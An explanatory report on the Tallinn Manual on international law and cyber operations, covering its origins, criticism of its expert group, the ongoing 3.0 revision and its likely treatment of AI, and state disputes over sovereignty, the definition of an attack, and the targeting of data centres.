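# The Tallinn Manual 3.0 project and its treatment of artificial intelligence and autonomous cyber operations

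## What is the Tallinn Manual, and what authority does it have?

The Tallinn Manual is a book in which a group of lawyers set out how international law applies to cyber operations, meaning the use of computers and networks to spy on, disrupt or damage other computers and whatever depends on them. It is named after the capital of Estonia, home of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training institution that invited the lawyers and hosted their meetings. The first edition appeared in 2013 and dealt with war. Tallinn Manual 2.0 replaced it in 2017 and also covered peacetime, and in 2021 the CCDCOE launched a project to revise the manual again. The manual is written for governments' legal advisers, who use it even though no government has adopted it and it has no legal force of its own.

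### From the attacks on Estonia to 154 rules

In 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet-era war memorial, hackers flooded the country's servers with so much traffic that government sites, banks and news outlets largely shut down for about three weeks. *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, a 2017 essay in the Texas Law Review, traces the manual's whole shape to this episode. Estonia was a NATO member, and its government and allies wanted to know whether such an event could trigger the alliance's duty of collective defence. In 2008, NATO accredited the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE). Despite its name, the centre is outside NATO's command structure and receives no NATO funding, as Schmitt explains in *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013). Its member nations own, staff and finance it, Defense Daily reported in 2017.

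In 2009 the centre asked an International Group of Experts, led by Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College, to write a manual on cyber warfare. Lawyers had already written similar manuals on war at sea (the San Remo Manual of 1994) and on air and missile warfare (the Harvard Manual of 2009). The cyber manual's 95 rules covered when a state may resort to force and how it must fight once a conflict has begun. They barely addressed ordinary espionage, theft of trade secrets and crime.

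*The Tallinn Manual as an international event* (2013), a review from the Estonian think tank ICDS, reports that the experts concluded the 2007 operations against Estonia were neither a use of force nor an armed attack. The event that had prompted the first edition therefore fell mostly outside its scope. In *Tallinn 2.0* (2015), on the national security law site Lawfare, Paul Rosenzweig called that edition magisterial but "of modest practical importance", because nearly all conflict in cyberspace stays below the level of an armed attack.

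The 2017 edition filled the gap by adding state responsibility, human rights, diplomatic law, telecommunications and the law of the sea, air and space to the older material on war. It has 154 rules and, by the CCDCOE's count, nineteen authors.

### The law the experts restate

International law comes mainly from treaties and custom. A treaty binds the states that join it, while customary law binds all states. Lawyers recognize a customary rule when states generally follow a practice and believe the law requires it, a belief known as *opinio juris*. Sending condolences after an earthquake, for example, is a common practice but not a customary rule, because governments do not feel legally obliged to do it. A state that objects persistently while a customary rule is forming may be exempt from it.

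Both sources provide little law on cyber operations. Few treaties deal with them directly, states classify most of what they do, and in 2017 states had seldom explained their legal views in public, as Schmitt concedes in *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*. The experts therefore took general rules older than the internet and asked how each applies to cyber operations. They claim to restate *lex lata*, the law as it is, and to leave out *lex ferenda*, the law as someone might wish it to be.

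The peacetime rules begin with sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory, including the servers and cables on it. Rule 4 forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The clearest case is an agent who enters a foreign country and infects a machine there from a USB stick. *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (Jensen, 2018), an account by a member of both expert groups, includes this example. States disagree on whether sovereignty is a rule that can be broken or only a principle behind other rules. The ban on intervention is narrower. It covers only coercion in matters that are the target state's own business, such as its choice of political system.

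For a state to be responsible for a breach, the conduct must also be attributable to it, meaning that the law treats the conduct as the state's own act. Anything a state's own organs do counts, even when they exceed their orders. Private hackers' operations count only if the hackers act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the operation as its own. This test is strict enough that, on Jensen's reading, a government could supply the tools, pick the targets and set the date, and still not be responsible.

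A state that has suffered an attributable breach may respond with countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts directed at the state in breach to make it stop. They must be proportionate to the injury and stay below the use of force. Countermeasures are not available against a private group, so the victim has to rely on due diligence, a state's duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to harm the rights of other states. Jensen shows that this may achieve little. If terrorists in state A attack state C through servers in state B, A and B have no duty to monitor their networks and owe nothing until they know of the harm. By then C has already suffered it, and C must wait while A and B decide whether they believe the accusation and what they can feasibly do. The duty itself is also disputed. The experts wrote that states "must" exercise due diligence, while states negotiating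 at the United Nations would agree only to "should".

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict. Its central term is "attack", which means an act of violence against the adversary and is much narrower than what newspapers call a cyberattack. Three duties govern attacks. Distinction requires attackers to target only military objectives and fighters. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the practical steps an attacker must take beforehand, such as verifying the target and choosing the less harmful weapon. In 2013 the experts all agreed that cyber attacks on civilians are unlawful, but they disagreed about which operations are attacks, and states still do.

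### How a rule comes about

For the 2017 edition, specialists in each field first drafted rules with commentary. Editors reworked the drafts and sent them to outside reviewers. The International Group of Experts then revised them in three week-long sessions in 2015 and 2016. After more review, the group adopted the chapters at a final meeting in April 2016. Observers from bodies such as the International Committee of the Red Cross joined the discussions but had no vote.

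Every expert must agree to a black-letter rule, the short numbered statement in bold type, so one person can block it. Vaguer wording is the obvious way to get past a deadlock, and Schmitt admits in the 2013 introduction that the group wrote broadly where treaties and practice gave no precise answer. The commentary below each rule records disagreements in set phrases, which Jensen explains. "Majority" and "minority" have their normal meanings. "Some of the Experts" means several people or a small minority, and "a few" usually means one person, sometimes two. "Acknowledged a view" means that none of the experts held it.

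States had avoided involvement in the first edition. For the second, the Dutch foreign ministry involved them through a series of meetings called the Hague Process, where delegates could comment on working drafts unofficially and off the record. Legal advisers from more than 35 states attended a consultation in 2015. Most of those states were neither Western nor in NATO, and Lawfare lists Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Brazil among them. Delegations from more than 50 states and international organisations took part across three two-day sessions. Some sent written comments, and the experts often refined the text in response, but the experts made the final decisions.

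Rule 32, on peacetime cyber espionage, is a good specimen of what this method produces. It reads that such espionage by states "does not per se violate international law", but that the method a state uses might. Espionage here means gathering information, or trying to, through cyber capabilities and in secret or under false pretences. All the experts accepted that no rule of international law bans spying as such, and all accepted that a spy can break some other rule along the way. (Most states punish it under their domestic law, which is a separate matter.)

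The experts agreed on the rules, which are printed in bold, but the commentary below them records disagreements. One concerned an operator who copies files from a foreign ministry without leaving their own country. The majority saw no violation, however much the operator takes, while a few thought that a theft could be severe enough to be unlawful. The Cipher Brief's *A Reference for Cyber Operations* quotes the commentary's statement that the group was "incapable of achieving consensus" on the point. If Jensen's "a few" has its usual meaning, only one or two of the nineteen experts may have dissented.

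When a spy travels to the ministry and plugs in a USB stick, the majority of the experts found a violation of sovereignty because the spy was physically present. The rest treated espionage as an exception to sovereignty. *Peacetime cyber espionage*, in the CCDCOE's online guide, also notes that for the majority, calling an operation espionage does not excuse a violation. The experts agreed that a state may plant worthless but tempting files to study intruders. They disagreed about files that infect the thief's own machine, which the majority thought lawful. Very little of this detail appears in the rule itself.

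### Why the manual binds nobody

Only states make international law. The statute of the International Court of Justice lists the writings of leading scholars as a "subsidiary means" for determining what the rules are, and Tanodomdej (2019), in *The Tallinn Manuals and the Making of the International Law*, points out that the manual has no authority beyond this. States must follow one of its black-letter rules only if the rule correctly states customary law, which would bind them even if the manual did not exist.

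The book is also not NATO doctrine. The experts, including those who held government posts, acted in their personal capacity, and Schmitt says the book is not endorsed by the centre, its sponsoring nations or NATO. When a press report described the first edition as commissioned by NATO, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, explained that it "is not a NATO policy document".

In *Lex Lata Comes with a Date* (2019), Boer argues that the experts insist they restate existing law because the manual's format requires it. Government lawyers drafting memoranda need the law as it is, not as it ought to be, so a manual for them has to state the law as of a given date, which for the second edition is June 2016. The date also protects the experts. If states later act differently, the experts can reply that their account was correct at the time. Schmitt himself expected some departures from the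 manual. He said in 2013 that if a massive cyber operation disrupted American life without causing damage or injury, he was "absolutely convinced" the United States would call it an armed attack, regardless of what the rules he had just published implied.

Early evidence that states treat the rules as law was weak. *A Rule Book on the Shelf* (Efrony and Shany, 2018) examined eleven cyber incidents from after 2013 and found it unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules.

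### Whose law is it?

The most persistent complaint concerns the choice of experts. The first group came from a few Western countries, with seven members from the United States and none from Russia, China, Iran or Israel, all of which have reportedly conducted cyber operations. Tanodomdej adds that Schmitt had full discretion over the selection and that nobody published the criteria. The group regularly consulted the military manuals of Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States as evidence of how states understand the law of war. The ICDS reviewer, though pleased that Tallinn had become known in international law, objected that the group included no expert from any former Warsaw Pact country.

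A sharper version of the charge concerns the experts' method. They listed eight factors, including severity, immediacy and military character, to help states judge when others would call a cyber operation a use of force. The list comes from a 1999 article by Schmitt, and Tanodomdej finds no state practice or *opinio juris* supporting it in either the article or the manual. The experts offered the factors as a prediction of how states would react, which weakens the criticism somewhat, but a prediction also needs evidence. Huang Zhixiong of Wuhan University made a related point, reported by Lawfare, that the first edition artificially suggested a consensus on what counts as force.

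Huang then joined the second group, which is part of the reply to the objection. For the 2017 edition, the project recruited members from China, Japan, Thailand, Belarus and Israel, consulted dozens of governments, and recorded dissent in the commentary. These were improvements, although Westerners remained the majority. But the new members approved only the peacetime rules. The second group replaced the first nine rules of the 2013 text, while the remaining rules, on force and armed conflict, were still the work of the original group, which alone approved the changes to them. Schmitt states in the introduction that these rules do not represent the views of the experts convened for the second edition. The objection therefore still largely applies to the rules that govern attacks, including the eight factors.

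*Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace* traces another bias to the project's origin. Because an attack on a NATO member prompted the project, specialists in the law of war came first and wrote detailed rules. As a result, about half of the book's more than 600 pages concern war, while human rights law gets some 30 pages of much vaguer rules. The essay suggests that if the project had been prompted by the news that American intelligence had tapped Angela Merkel's phone, human rights lawyers might have written a "Berlin Manual" on surveillance, with the law of war added later.

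The same essay explains why governments engaged with a book that cannot bind them. If they stayed silent, private experts might outpace them and push the law in a direction they did not want, so the Dutch government convened the Hague Process. A foreign ministry invited to comment must also decide whether to send anyone, from which department, and with what instructions. The drafters wanted this effect and openly pressed states to develop the law themselves. At the American launch in February 2017, Jensen asked Schmitt which part of the manual was most likely to change within five years. Schmitt answered that states would need to clarify their positions on sovereignty.

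## Who is revising the manual, how far have they got, and will it cover AI?

Within four years of that launch, states had begun to publish the kind of positions Schmitt was asking for, and the CCDCOE started a project to revise the manual in light of them. Schmitt directs it, as he directed the first two editions. The centre planned five years of work, from 2021 to 2026, but as of early December 2026 there is no public draft or publication date. The editors have not announced whether the new edition will cover AI. The best clues come from other books that some of the same people have been writing.

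### From an invitation to a five-year plan

The CCDCOE first planned to follow the 2017 edition with a practical reference for cyber commands, the military units that conduct cyber operations. According to an older version of its page on the manual, this reference would come out of an assessment of cyber scenarios from legal, technical, strategic and operational angles. It would have covered how to use the 2017 rules, whereas Tallinn Manual 3.0 reopens the rules themselves.

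The University of Texas School of Law's *Michael N. Schmitt*, a curriculum vitae from about 2023, lists Schmitt as editor of "Tallinn 3.0" from 2020, while the CCDCOE dates the project's launch to 2021. Both dates are probably right, because Schmitt seems to have had the job before the work started. The University of Reading, where he became a professor in 2020, announced that the centre "has committed to host" the revision and printed his response to the invitation to direct it again.

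His response also attributes the timing to advancing technology, societies' growing dependence on cyberspace, and states "taking stands" on the law through what they said and did. For the manual to stay useful to the people who handle cyber matters for their governments, he wrote, "we must act now". By 2021, much of the evidence of states' views on the law was newer than the 2017 edition.

### What the editors work from

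Soon after the launch, the CCDCOE invited experts around the world to contribute. Its invitation lists four kinds of material for the revision: state practice, states' official statements on international law, the activities of international organisations and the forums they sponsor, and the work of eminent scholars. State practice and official statements are the usual evidence of customary law, and debates at the United Nations also show what states are willing to say in front of one another.

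The editors have more evidence from states than the experts had in 2017, so a new edition could drop a rule that governments have come to reject, or turn a majority view in the commentary into a black-letter rule. But a state may publish a strict view of sovereignty while its intelligence service breaks into foreign networks, and the editors would have to decide how much weight to give the statement. Many states have published nothing, which could mean that they agree or only that they are being cautious.

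Schmitt gave sovereignty in cyberspace and which cyber operations count as attacks under IHL as examples of subjects on which states had begun to speak. If the definition of an attack is open to revision, the wartime half of the book probably is too, and the CCDCOE now describes its task as revising the "existing editions", in the plural. In 2017 the original, Western group kept control of the wartime rules. Revising them would address one of the better-founded complaints about that edition, provided that a broader group approves the result.

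The centre set up an online tool to collect experts' suggestions on the 2017 rules and their commentary. Kadri Kaska, the head of its law branch, said that legal advisers and scholars faced more and more questions that their countries needed practical answers to, and that the centre wanted to draw on their experience. Schmitt said that input from around the world would ensure the manual reflects "all reasonable views" of the law.

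This partly answers critics who said that a few Westerners had written the manual for everyone. A lawyer in Jakarta could now object to the wording of Rule 4 without being invited to Tallinn. But the editors still decide which views are reasonable, and the centre did not say in its invitation how they will weigh the comments or whether they will publish them.

Governments were consulted on the second edition through the Hague Process, and it is unclear whether the third has an equivalent. Estonia's foreign ministry has held meetings on the same subjects. Its *Tallinn Workshops on International Law and Cyber Operations* (2024) describes a session on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which opened with a survey of the UN Charter, the UN's expert groups on cyber security, the 2017 manual and states' positions. The speaker also drew on the International Court of Justice's judgments in *Nicaragua*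 and *Corfu Channel*. The manual's editors need much the same material, but this is not enough to make the workshops a consultation on the new edition.

The legal standing of the book will not change: the CCDCOE promises another non-binding "objective restatement" of the law.

### The editors and contributors

Schmitt has spent much of his career on books of this kind. After twenty years as a US Air Force lawyer, he sat on the drafting committee of the Harvard Manual on air and missile warfare, directed both Tallinn editions, and was editor-in-chief of the Woomera Manual on military space operations from 2016 to 2019. Few people know better how to get international lawyers to agree on wording. But some critics thought the first edition depended too much on him, and he is in charge again.

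His co-general editor, Marko Milanovic, has a different background. According to the University of Reading's *Professor Marko Milanovic*, he directs the law school's research group on global law, has acted as counsel or adviser in cases before the European Court of Human Rights, and advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on cyber-enabled crimes. In 2021 and 2022 he was one of three experts whom the UN human rights chief appointed to examine alleged abuses in Belarus. Judging from his record, he may be well placed to strengthen the manual's thin treatment of human rights law. The two editors published an article together in 2020 on cyber attacks and misinformation during a pandemic. Both hold chairs at Reading, so having two general editors adds little geographical breadth.

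There may be a third editor. In 2021 the security company Binary Defense reported that three experts in cyber law would write the text and about twenty others from various countries would review it. This is weak evidence, because the report is second-hand and wrongly dates the first manual to 2007. Liis Vihul, managing editor of the 2017 edition and now an ambassador of the CCDCOE, would be an obvious candidate, but the biographical note to her *International Cyber Law Strategy for the UN Global Mechanism* (2026) mentions only her work on the 2017 edition.

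The number of authors matters because it could affect who can block a rule. Every expert could in 2017, but if three people now write the rules and twenty review them, the reviewers might only be able to send comments. The CCDCOE did not address this in its invitation.

Specialists outside the editorial team are supplying material too. In June 2025 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice announced in *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025) that Webb, its director, and Moynihan, its head of accountability in international law, had contributed material on the peaceful settlement of disputes. The announcement does not specify an edition, but they were almost certainly working on the new one, since the previous edition came out in 2017. Specialists also wrote the first drafts for that edition, and the project seems to have kept the practice. No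 full list of the experts appears to be public, so it is hard to judge whether this group is broader than the last.

### How far the work has got

Schmitt's most recent account of the project's progress seems to date from its first year. On 3 October 2021, he answered questions about its status in *International law and cyber ops* (2021), a post on Lawfire, a Duke University blog.

Since then the evidence has been indirect. Milanovic's profile at the University of Reading still described the project as "ongoing" in late November 2026, as did his author page on Just Security, an American national security site, in August. The two pages share most of their wording, so they count as one piece of evidence, and academic biographies are often out of date. But the Reading profile includes work he did in 2024, so somebody has updated it since the project began, and a general editor would be unlikely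 to leave a finished book off his own profile.

The experts adopted the last chapters of the second edition in April 2016 and launched the book in February 2017, ten months later. At that pace, publishing the third edition by the end of 2026 would have required an agreed text by about February 2026, and nobody has announced one. Publication this year therefore looks very unlikely. The five-year schedule was only a plan, and the centre has not publicly set a new date.

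### Will the new edition cover AI?

The launch statements give little indication of whether the manual will cover AI. Kaska spoke of digital technologies that "evolve" and Schmitt of technology that "advances", but neither mentioned AI. This is only weak evidence that the manual will leave AI out, since both spoke at the start of the project, before chatbots made AI an everyday subject in foreign ministries.

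The 2017 edition gives the editors little to build on regarding autonomy. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in their introduction to the CCDCOE book *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, point out that the manual mentions autonomous operation when it defines "software agents" and "worms" (programs that copy themselves from one machine to another). It does not examine what their autonomy means for the law.

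The editors could add rules about AI or discuss it in the commentary on the existing rules. The manual's format favours the commentary, because a black-letter rule must restate existing law. To support a rule on AI, the experts would need a treaty or enough state practice and *opinio juris* specific to AI. In the commentary, they need only consider how a general rule, such as the ban on violating sovereignty, applies when software selects the target. AI is therefore more likely to appear in examples throughout the book than in its own chapter, though this is a prediction based on the manual's method and the editors could decide otherwise.

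### The work on AI around the manual

The centre and Schmitt were already working on the subject when the project began, which is a better reason to expect some coverage. The CCDCOE published *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* in 2021, the year the project launched. Its editors were Rain Liivoja of the University of Queensland and Ann Väljataga, a legal researcher at the centre. An autonomous cyber capability is a cyber tool that can operate without real-time human intervention, whether or not it uses AI.

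Liivoja and Väljataga wanted to connect two separate debates, one on autonomous weapons and one on cyber security. A UN group on lethal autonomous weapons had agreed that states developing such weapons must consider protecting them against hacking, but it avoided the idea that a cyber tool might itself be an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon officials who drafted the US directive on autonomy in weapons also left out cyber tools, because time was short and the subject was already complicated. Delegates to a separate UN working group on cyber security noted that autonomous features could make technology less predictable and cause "anxiety and mistrust", but they did not think this changed the basic legal questions.

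The two editors found the separation odd, because programmers write cyber tools in advance to do a particular job, so the tools tend to be autonomous anyway. Their example is Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in 2010 in the control systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. A person had to help it into the plant's computers, but it then manipulated data without further instructions from its makers. On this view, AI did not create the problem, although machine learning can make a tool more autonomous and increases the speed and scale of an operation.

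The book's chapters cover much of the same law as the manual. Schmitt, the director of Tallinn Manual 3.0, wrote the one on sovereignty and intervention, so he has already published an analysis of how two of the manual's main peacetime rules apply to autonomous tools. He is not obliged to use that analysis in the new edition, and a notice at the front of the book says that it contains only its authors' opinions. Jensen wrote on precautions in attack, and others covered proportionality, attribution, legal reviews of new weapons, and the criminal responsibility of individuals and commanders. The centre's other book project in this area, *International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict: The AI-Cyber Interplay*, is about war.

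A third project, the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, is larger and closer in form to the Tallinn Manual. It is based at the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point. Schmitt leads it with Sean Watts, and Klaudia Klonowska is its managing director. They want to give commanders and their legal advisers a practical guide to the law on developing, fielding and using AI. Drafting began on 15 January 2025, when the directors first met the drafters. The institute expects the work to run into 2027 and plans to consult representatives of states.

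Partner institutions prepare much of the manual through workshops on particular subjects. On 12 and 13 October 2025, the US Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy held one to help draft a section on legal obligations in AI-enabled cyber operations. Two weeks earlier, Brigham Young University hosted one on operations that are not attacks, a category that is very important for cyber operations because many of them cause no damage. Further meetings dealt with war at sea, state responsibility, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. AI companies took part in one of these meetings, in May 2025.

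The partners the institute has announced come from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Singapore, and several belong to the American armed forces. Critics objected that a few Western countries dominated the first Tallinn group, and the Lieber Manual could therefore face the same objection. The Singapore partner has, however, organised workshops on Southeast Asian and Asia-Pacific views, and a journal there has published a special issue from one of the workshops.

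The two manuals share a director and are also linked through the University of Reading, where both of the known Tallinn editors work and which is a partner in the Lieber project. Klonowska presented some of the Lieber project's early insights at the CyCon conference in Tallinn in May 2026. Neither the CCDCOE nor the Lieber Institute describes an arrangement in which the Lieber Manual covers AI so that Tallinn Manual 3.0 need not, though these links might suggest one.

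Such a division would also leave a gap. The Lieber Manual is about warfare and military operations, while most hostile cyber operations take place in peacetime, and intelligence services or criminals run many of them. If an intelligence agency used an AI system to hack a foreign ministry in peacetime, a government lawyer would look first to the peacetime half of the Tallinn Manual. The Lieber workshop on state responsibility might help with attribution, but a guide for commanders is unlikely to cover sovereignty, intervention or due diligence fully.

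## What do the new national positions change?

Since 2017, dozens of governments have published national positions, which state how they think international law applies to cyber operations. These positions are the main reason for revising the manual, but they also show that governments disagree about two of its most important rules, Rule 4 on sovereignty and Rule 92 on what counts as an attack.

### Who has published, and what a position is worth

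In 2017 Kubo Mačák, a law professor at the University of Exeter, argued in *From Cyber Norms to Cyber Rules* that states' reluctance to make law in this field had left a power vacuum. A treaty is unlikely to fill it soon. Schmitt (2022), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Conduct of Cyber Hostilities*, expected neither new treaties nor new customary law on cyber operations in war in the foreseeable future. He thought the law would change as states reinterpreted existing rules, and national positions show those changes in interpretation.

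The usual count of states with national positions is 37. Khotcholava (2026) gave that number in October in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, written for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). According to Maddern (2026), in *New study reveals how national cyber positions can shape the future*, Mačák uses the same figure in a new study and adds that most of the 37 are in the global North.

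Other counts differ because they measure different things. *Mapping the Position*, an article about sovereignty only, counts 27 states individually and the 55 members of the African Union jointly, because the Union adopted a common position in 2024. The European Union issued a declaration for its 27 members in the same year, so counting the members of both organisations gives 82 states before any others are added. But most African governments have published no position of their own. The African Union's common position is good evidence of what its members could all accept, and weaker evidence of what each of them thinks about points it leaves out.

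A national position binds no other state, and lawyers have not settled how much legal weight it carries. Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series* (2026), treats it as at least a supplementary aid to interpreting treaties and evidence of *opinio juris* for customary law. To establish custom, the editors would still need to find matching state practice. Mačák wants governments to state in each position how much weight they intend it to have. He also suggests that the UN's International Law Commission or the International Court of Justice could clarify this.

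The CCDCOE has been trying to get more states to publish national positions. In July 2025, with the University of Exeter and the foreign ministries of Estonia and Japan, it launched a guide for foreign ministries, the *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*. Mačák, Talita Dias and Ágnes Kasper wrote it, drawing on meetings with 46 states in Addis Ababa, Singapore and Washington. According to a Council of Europe document, participants often worried that without a position, private bodies or the global North might decide the law for them.

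The centre that hosts the manual is therefore also encouraging the national positions that the next edition will use as evidence. HaystackID's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE publish cyber law handbook guiding nation states* reports that the handbook does not tell governments what to think. Still, a ministry that uses it may well organise its position around the questions the Tallinn experts asked.

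### Is sovereignty a rule?

In the commentary on Rule 4, the 2017 experts described two ways of violating another state's sovereignty. The first is to cause physical damage on its territory or, at least sometimes, to make equipment there stop working. The experts could not agree on whether milder effects count. The second is to interfere with an inherently governmental function, such as running elections or collecting taxes, even if this causes no damage.

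Suppose a foreign intelligence service deletes a country's tax database in peacetime. The computers still work, but the tax authority no longer knows who owes what. Under Rule 4 of Tallinn Manual 2.0, this violates the country's sovereignty because it interferes with an inherently governmental function.

The United Kingdom does not accept that such a rule exists. In a speech in May 2018, Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, called sovereignty fundamental but said he was "not persuaded" that it created a specific prohibition on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. On this view, deleting the database is unlawful only if it is coercive or breaks some other rule. In 2022 a later attorney general, Suella Braverman, narrowed the practical difference by reading coercion broadly enough to cover, for example, operations that cut off essential medical care or energy.

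The Netherlands took the opposite view in 2019, calling respect for sovereignty "an obligation in its own right". The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of IL cyberspace* (2024) takes the same view and gives an example similar to the tax database, in which ransomware on government computers delays pension payments. The African Union's common position goes further than the 2017 experts did. It requires no minimum level of harm, so a state acts unlawfully as soon as it enters computer systems in another state without permission. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that a spy who copies a foreign ministry's files from abroad violates nothing, but under the African Union's position the spy's state breaks the law by entering the ministry's systems.

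The strongest point in Britain's favour is that states hack one another constantly and seldom protest that their sovereignty has been violated. But in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that the British navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in its waters. The British government therefore needs to explain why the rule would apply to ships but not to malware. The British view also disadvantages victims. A state may take countermeasures only against a breach of international law, so a state that denies the rule gives up a ground for responding when someone hacks its networks.

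The editors will probably keep Rule 4, since the United Kingdom is nearly alone in rejecting it outright. The national positions are less useful for setting the rule's threshold, because governments that accept the rule place that threshold anywhere from mere access to serious disruption.

### When is a cyber operation an attack?

IHL's main protections for civilians apply only to attacks, and the drafters who defined an attack as an act of violence were thinking of shells and bombs. Liivoja arranges the possible readings of "attack" for cyber operations on a scale from 0 to 4. He places the Tallinn experts and Ukraine on it, and the published positions of Israel, France and Costa Rica show roughly where those states belong. In the table, the tax database is now in a country at war, and the enemy's armed forces wipe it.

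| What makes a cyber operation an attack | Who takes this view | Is wiping the tax database an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Nothing, because code is not violence | No state in public | No |
| 1. Expected death, injury or physical damage | All the 2017 experts (Rule 92); Israel | No, if the machines are unharmed |
| 2. Also a loss of function that requires new physical components | Most of the 2017 experts; Ukraine | Only if the malware ruins hardware |
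| 3. Also disabling a system without physical damage | A minority of the 2017 experts; France | Yes, if the tax system stops working |
| 4. Also corrupting or destroying data | Several states, among them Costa Rica | Yes, even if the system still runs |

The answer can depend on technical details that a lawyer may not know when a commander asks for advice. If the malware only erases files, technicians can reinstall the software on the same machines, and the operation is not an attack under view 2. If it also corrupts the disk drives' firmware, they may have to replace the drives, in which case the operation is an attack. Under view 3, the answer depends on which files are deleted, because losing last year's returns may stop the system but losing an archive from the 1990s would not.

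In a recent Green Paper, Ukraine combined views 1 and 2, the position most of the Tallinn experts held. The paper seems to present this as a middle position between the experts' majority and a broader reading. The choice is surprising because a country targeted by destructive cyber operations might be expected to want the widest definition. By 2024 Russian hackers had used more than fifteen types of wiper, malware that destroys data, in their war against Ukraine, according to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024). One possible explanation is that Ukraine runs such operations too, and a wide definition would restrict its own hackers.

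If wiping the database is an attack, it is almost certainly unlawful, because tax records are civilian. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* explains that Schmitt does not accept economic or financial gain as a military advantage, so his test for military targets excludes the argument that taxes pay for the army. The US military's manual is more permissive about property that sustains a war effort.

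If a cyber operation is not an attack, the armed forces must still take constant care to spare civilians, but that duty is much vaguer. Oddly, Rule 4 forbids deleting a tax database in peacetime even if no machine is harmed, while in war the same deletion may fall outside the main rules that protect civilians.

### Is data an object?

Rule 100 defines civilian objects as all objects that are not military objectives. In 2017 most of the experts thought that data is not an object, because nobody can see or touch it. A minority would have protected at least the data that civilians depend on. Additional Protocol I of 1977, the treaty on which the rule is based, does not settle whether data is an object, because its definition is equally circular.

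The answer also affects Rule 92, which covers damage to objects. If the tax database is an object, wiping it damages an object and is an attack even on view 1. A government can therefore reach the result of view 4 without changing its definition of an attack. Costa Rica did this in 2023 when it declared civilian data to be civilian objects. Israel's 2020 position rules this out because it insists that only tangible things are objects.

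Those who want to protect data argue that losing pension and tax records harms a country far more than losing an office window, even though only the window is clearly an object. If all data is an object, however, a soldier who deletes a single post from a civilian website has attacked a civilian object, and few governments would accept that. The minority avoids this problem by protecting only essential data, but the treaty's wording does not distinguish essential data from other data.

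Liivoja attributes the dispute to technological change, because the drafters in 1977 could hardly have predicted how valuable data would become. He would like states to develop the law but considers broader treaty reform unrealistic for now.

### Striking the data centre instead

An attacker can also destroy data by bombing the building that holds it. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and caused severe fires, and a third centre, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls this the first documented case of deliberate military targeting of commercial data centres, but Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* says the drone in Bahrain may have been aimed at something else. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) reports that attacks on data centres in Russia and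 Ukraine had followed by October.

A drone strike raises neither of the disputes above. It is clearly violent and a building is clearly an object, so the only question is whether the building is a military objective. *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Schmitt, 2026) explains that the building must contribute effectively to military action and that hitting it must offer a definite military advantage. A centre that runs an army's AI systems would usually meet both conditions. The attacker must establish this before striking, but Iranian state television said that Iran had struck the centres "to identify the role" they played in supporting the enemy. No public evidence shows that any army was using the centres. If none was using them or about to, the strikes were unlawful.

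A data centre that serves both an army and civilians is a harder case. The analysis in Just Security treats the whole building as a lawful target once the armed forces use it, but the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* argues that lawyers must assess the building, the servers and the data separately. States also disagree about whether damage to civilian servers inside such a building counts when judging if a strike is proportionate. The United States and Israel do not count it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross does.

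If the tax database is on one of those servers, the loss of the server counts as civilian harm on the Red Cross's view, but the loss of the records counts only if data is an object. The old dispute about data therefore affects this calculation too. On the Red Cross's view, an attacker might also have to hack instead of bomb if hacking could cut off the army's access.

Hackers can also destroy the data in a data centre without damaging the building. In April 2024 the Kyiv Independent reported that Ukrainian hackers had destroyed 300 terabytes of data at a Russian data centre, an operation that War on the Rocks describes. Such an operation raises the question of whether destroying data without physical damage is an attack, which nobody would ask about a fire that destroyed the same data.

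Both general editors of Tallinn Manual 3.0 are working on these questions. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the justifications Russia and Ukraine gave for their strikes. A government's legal defence of a particular strike gives the editors state practice and a legal view together, which a position paper cannot do. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026), published nine days earlier, examines the role of the defender, whose peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians in a war.

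### Do governments use the manual?

The best early evidence is Efrony and Shany's 2018 study of eleven incidents, which left it unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn rules. They compared what the governments involved did with what the rules would lead one to expect, and found that governments differed in how much they wanted legal certainty. They thought the need to respond jointly to attacks might make the rules more attractive over time. Their method could not distinguish a government that rejected a rule from one that preferred to keep its legal reasoning private, and most national positions were published after their study.

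Some of those positions show that officials read the manual. The Czech Republic lists it among the academic projects it took into account, alongside the Oxford Process, another scholarly effort, and the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online collection of scenarios and state positions. Ukraine's Green Paper defines its own view by reference to the Tallinn experts. Both governments use the manual to frame the legal questions, but neither example shows that they regard its rules as binding.

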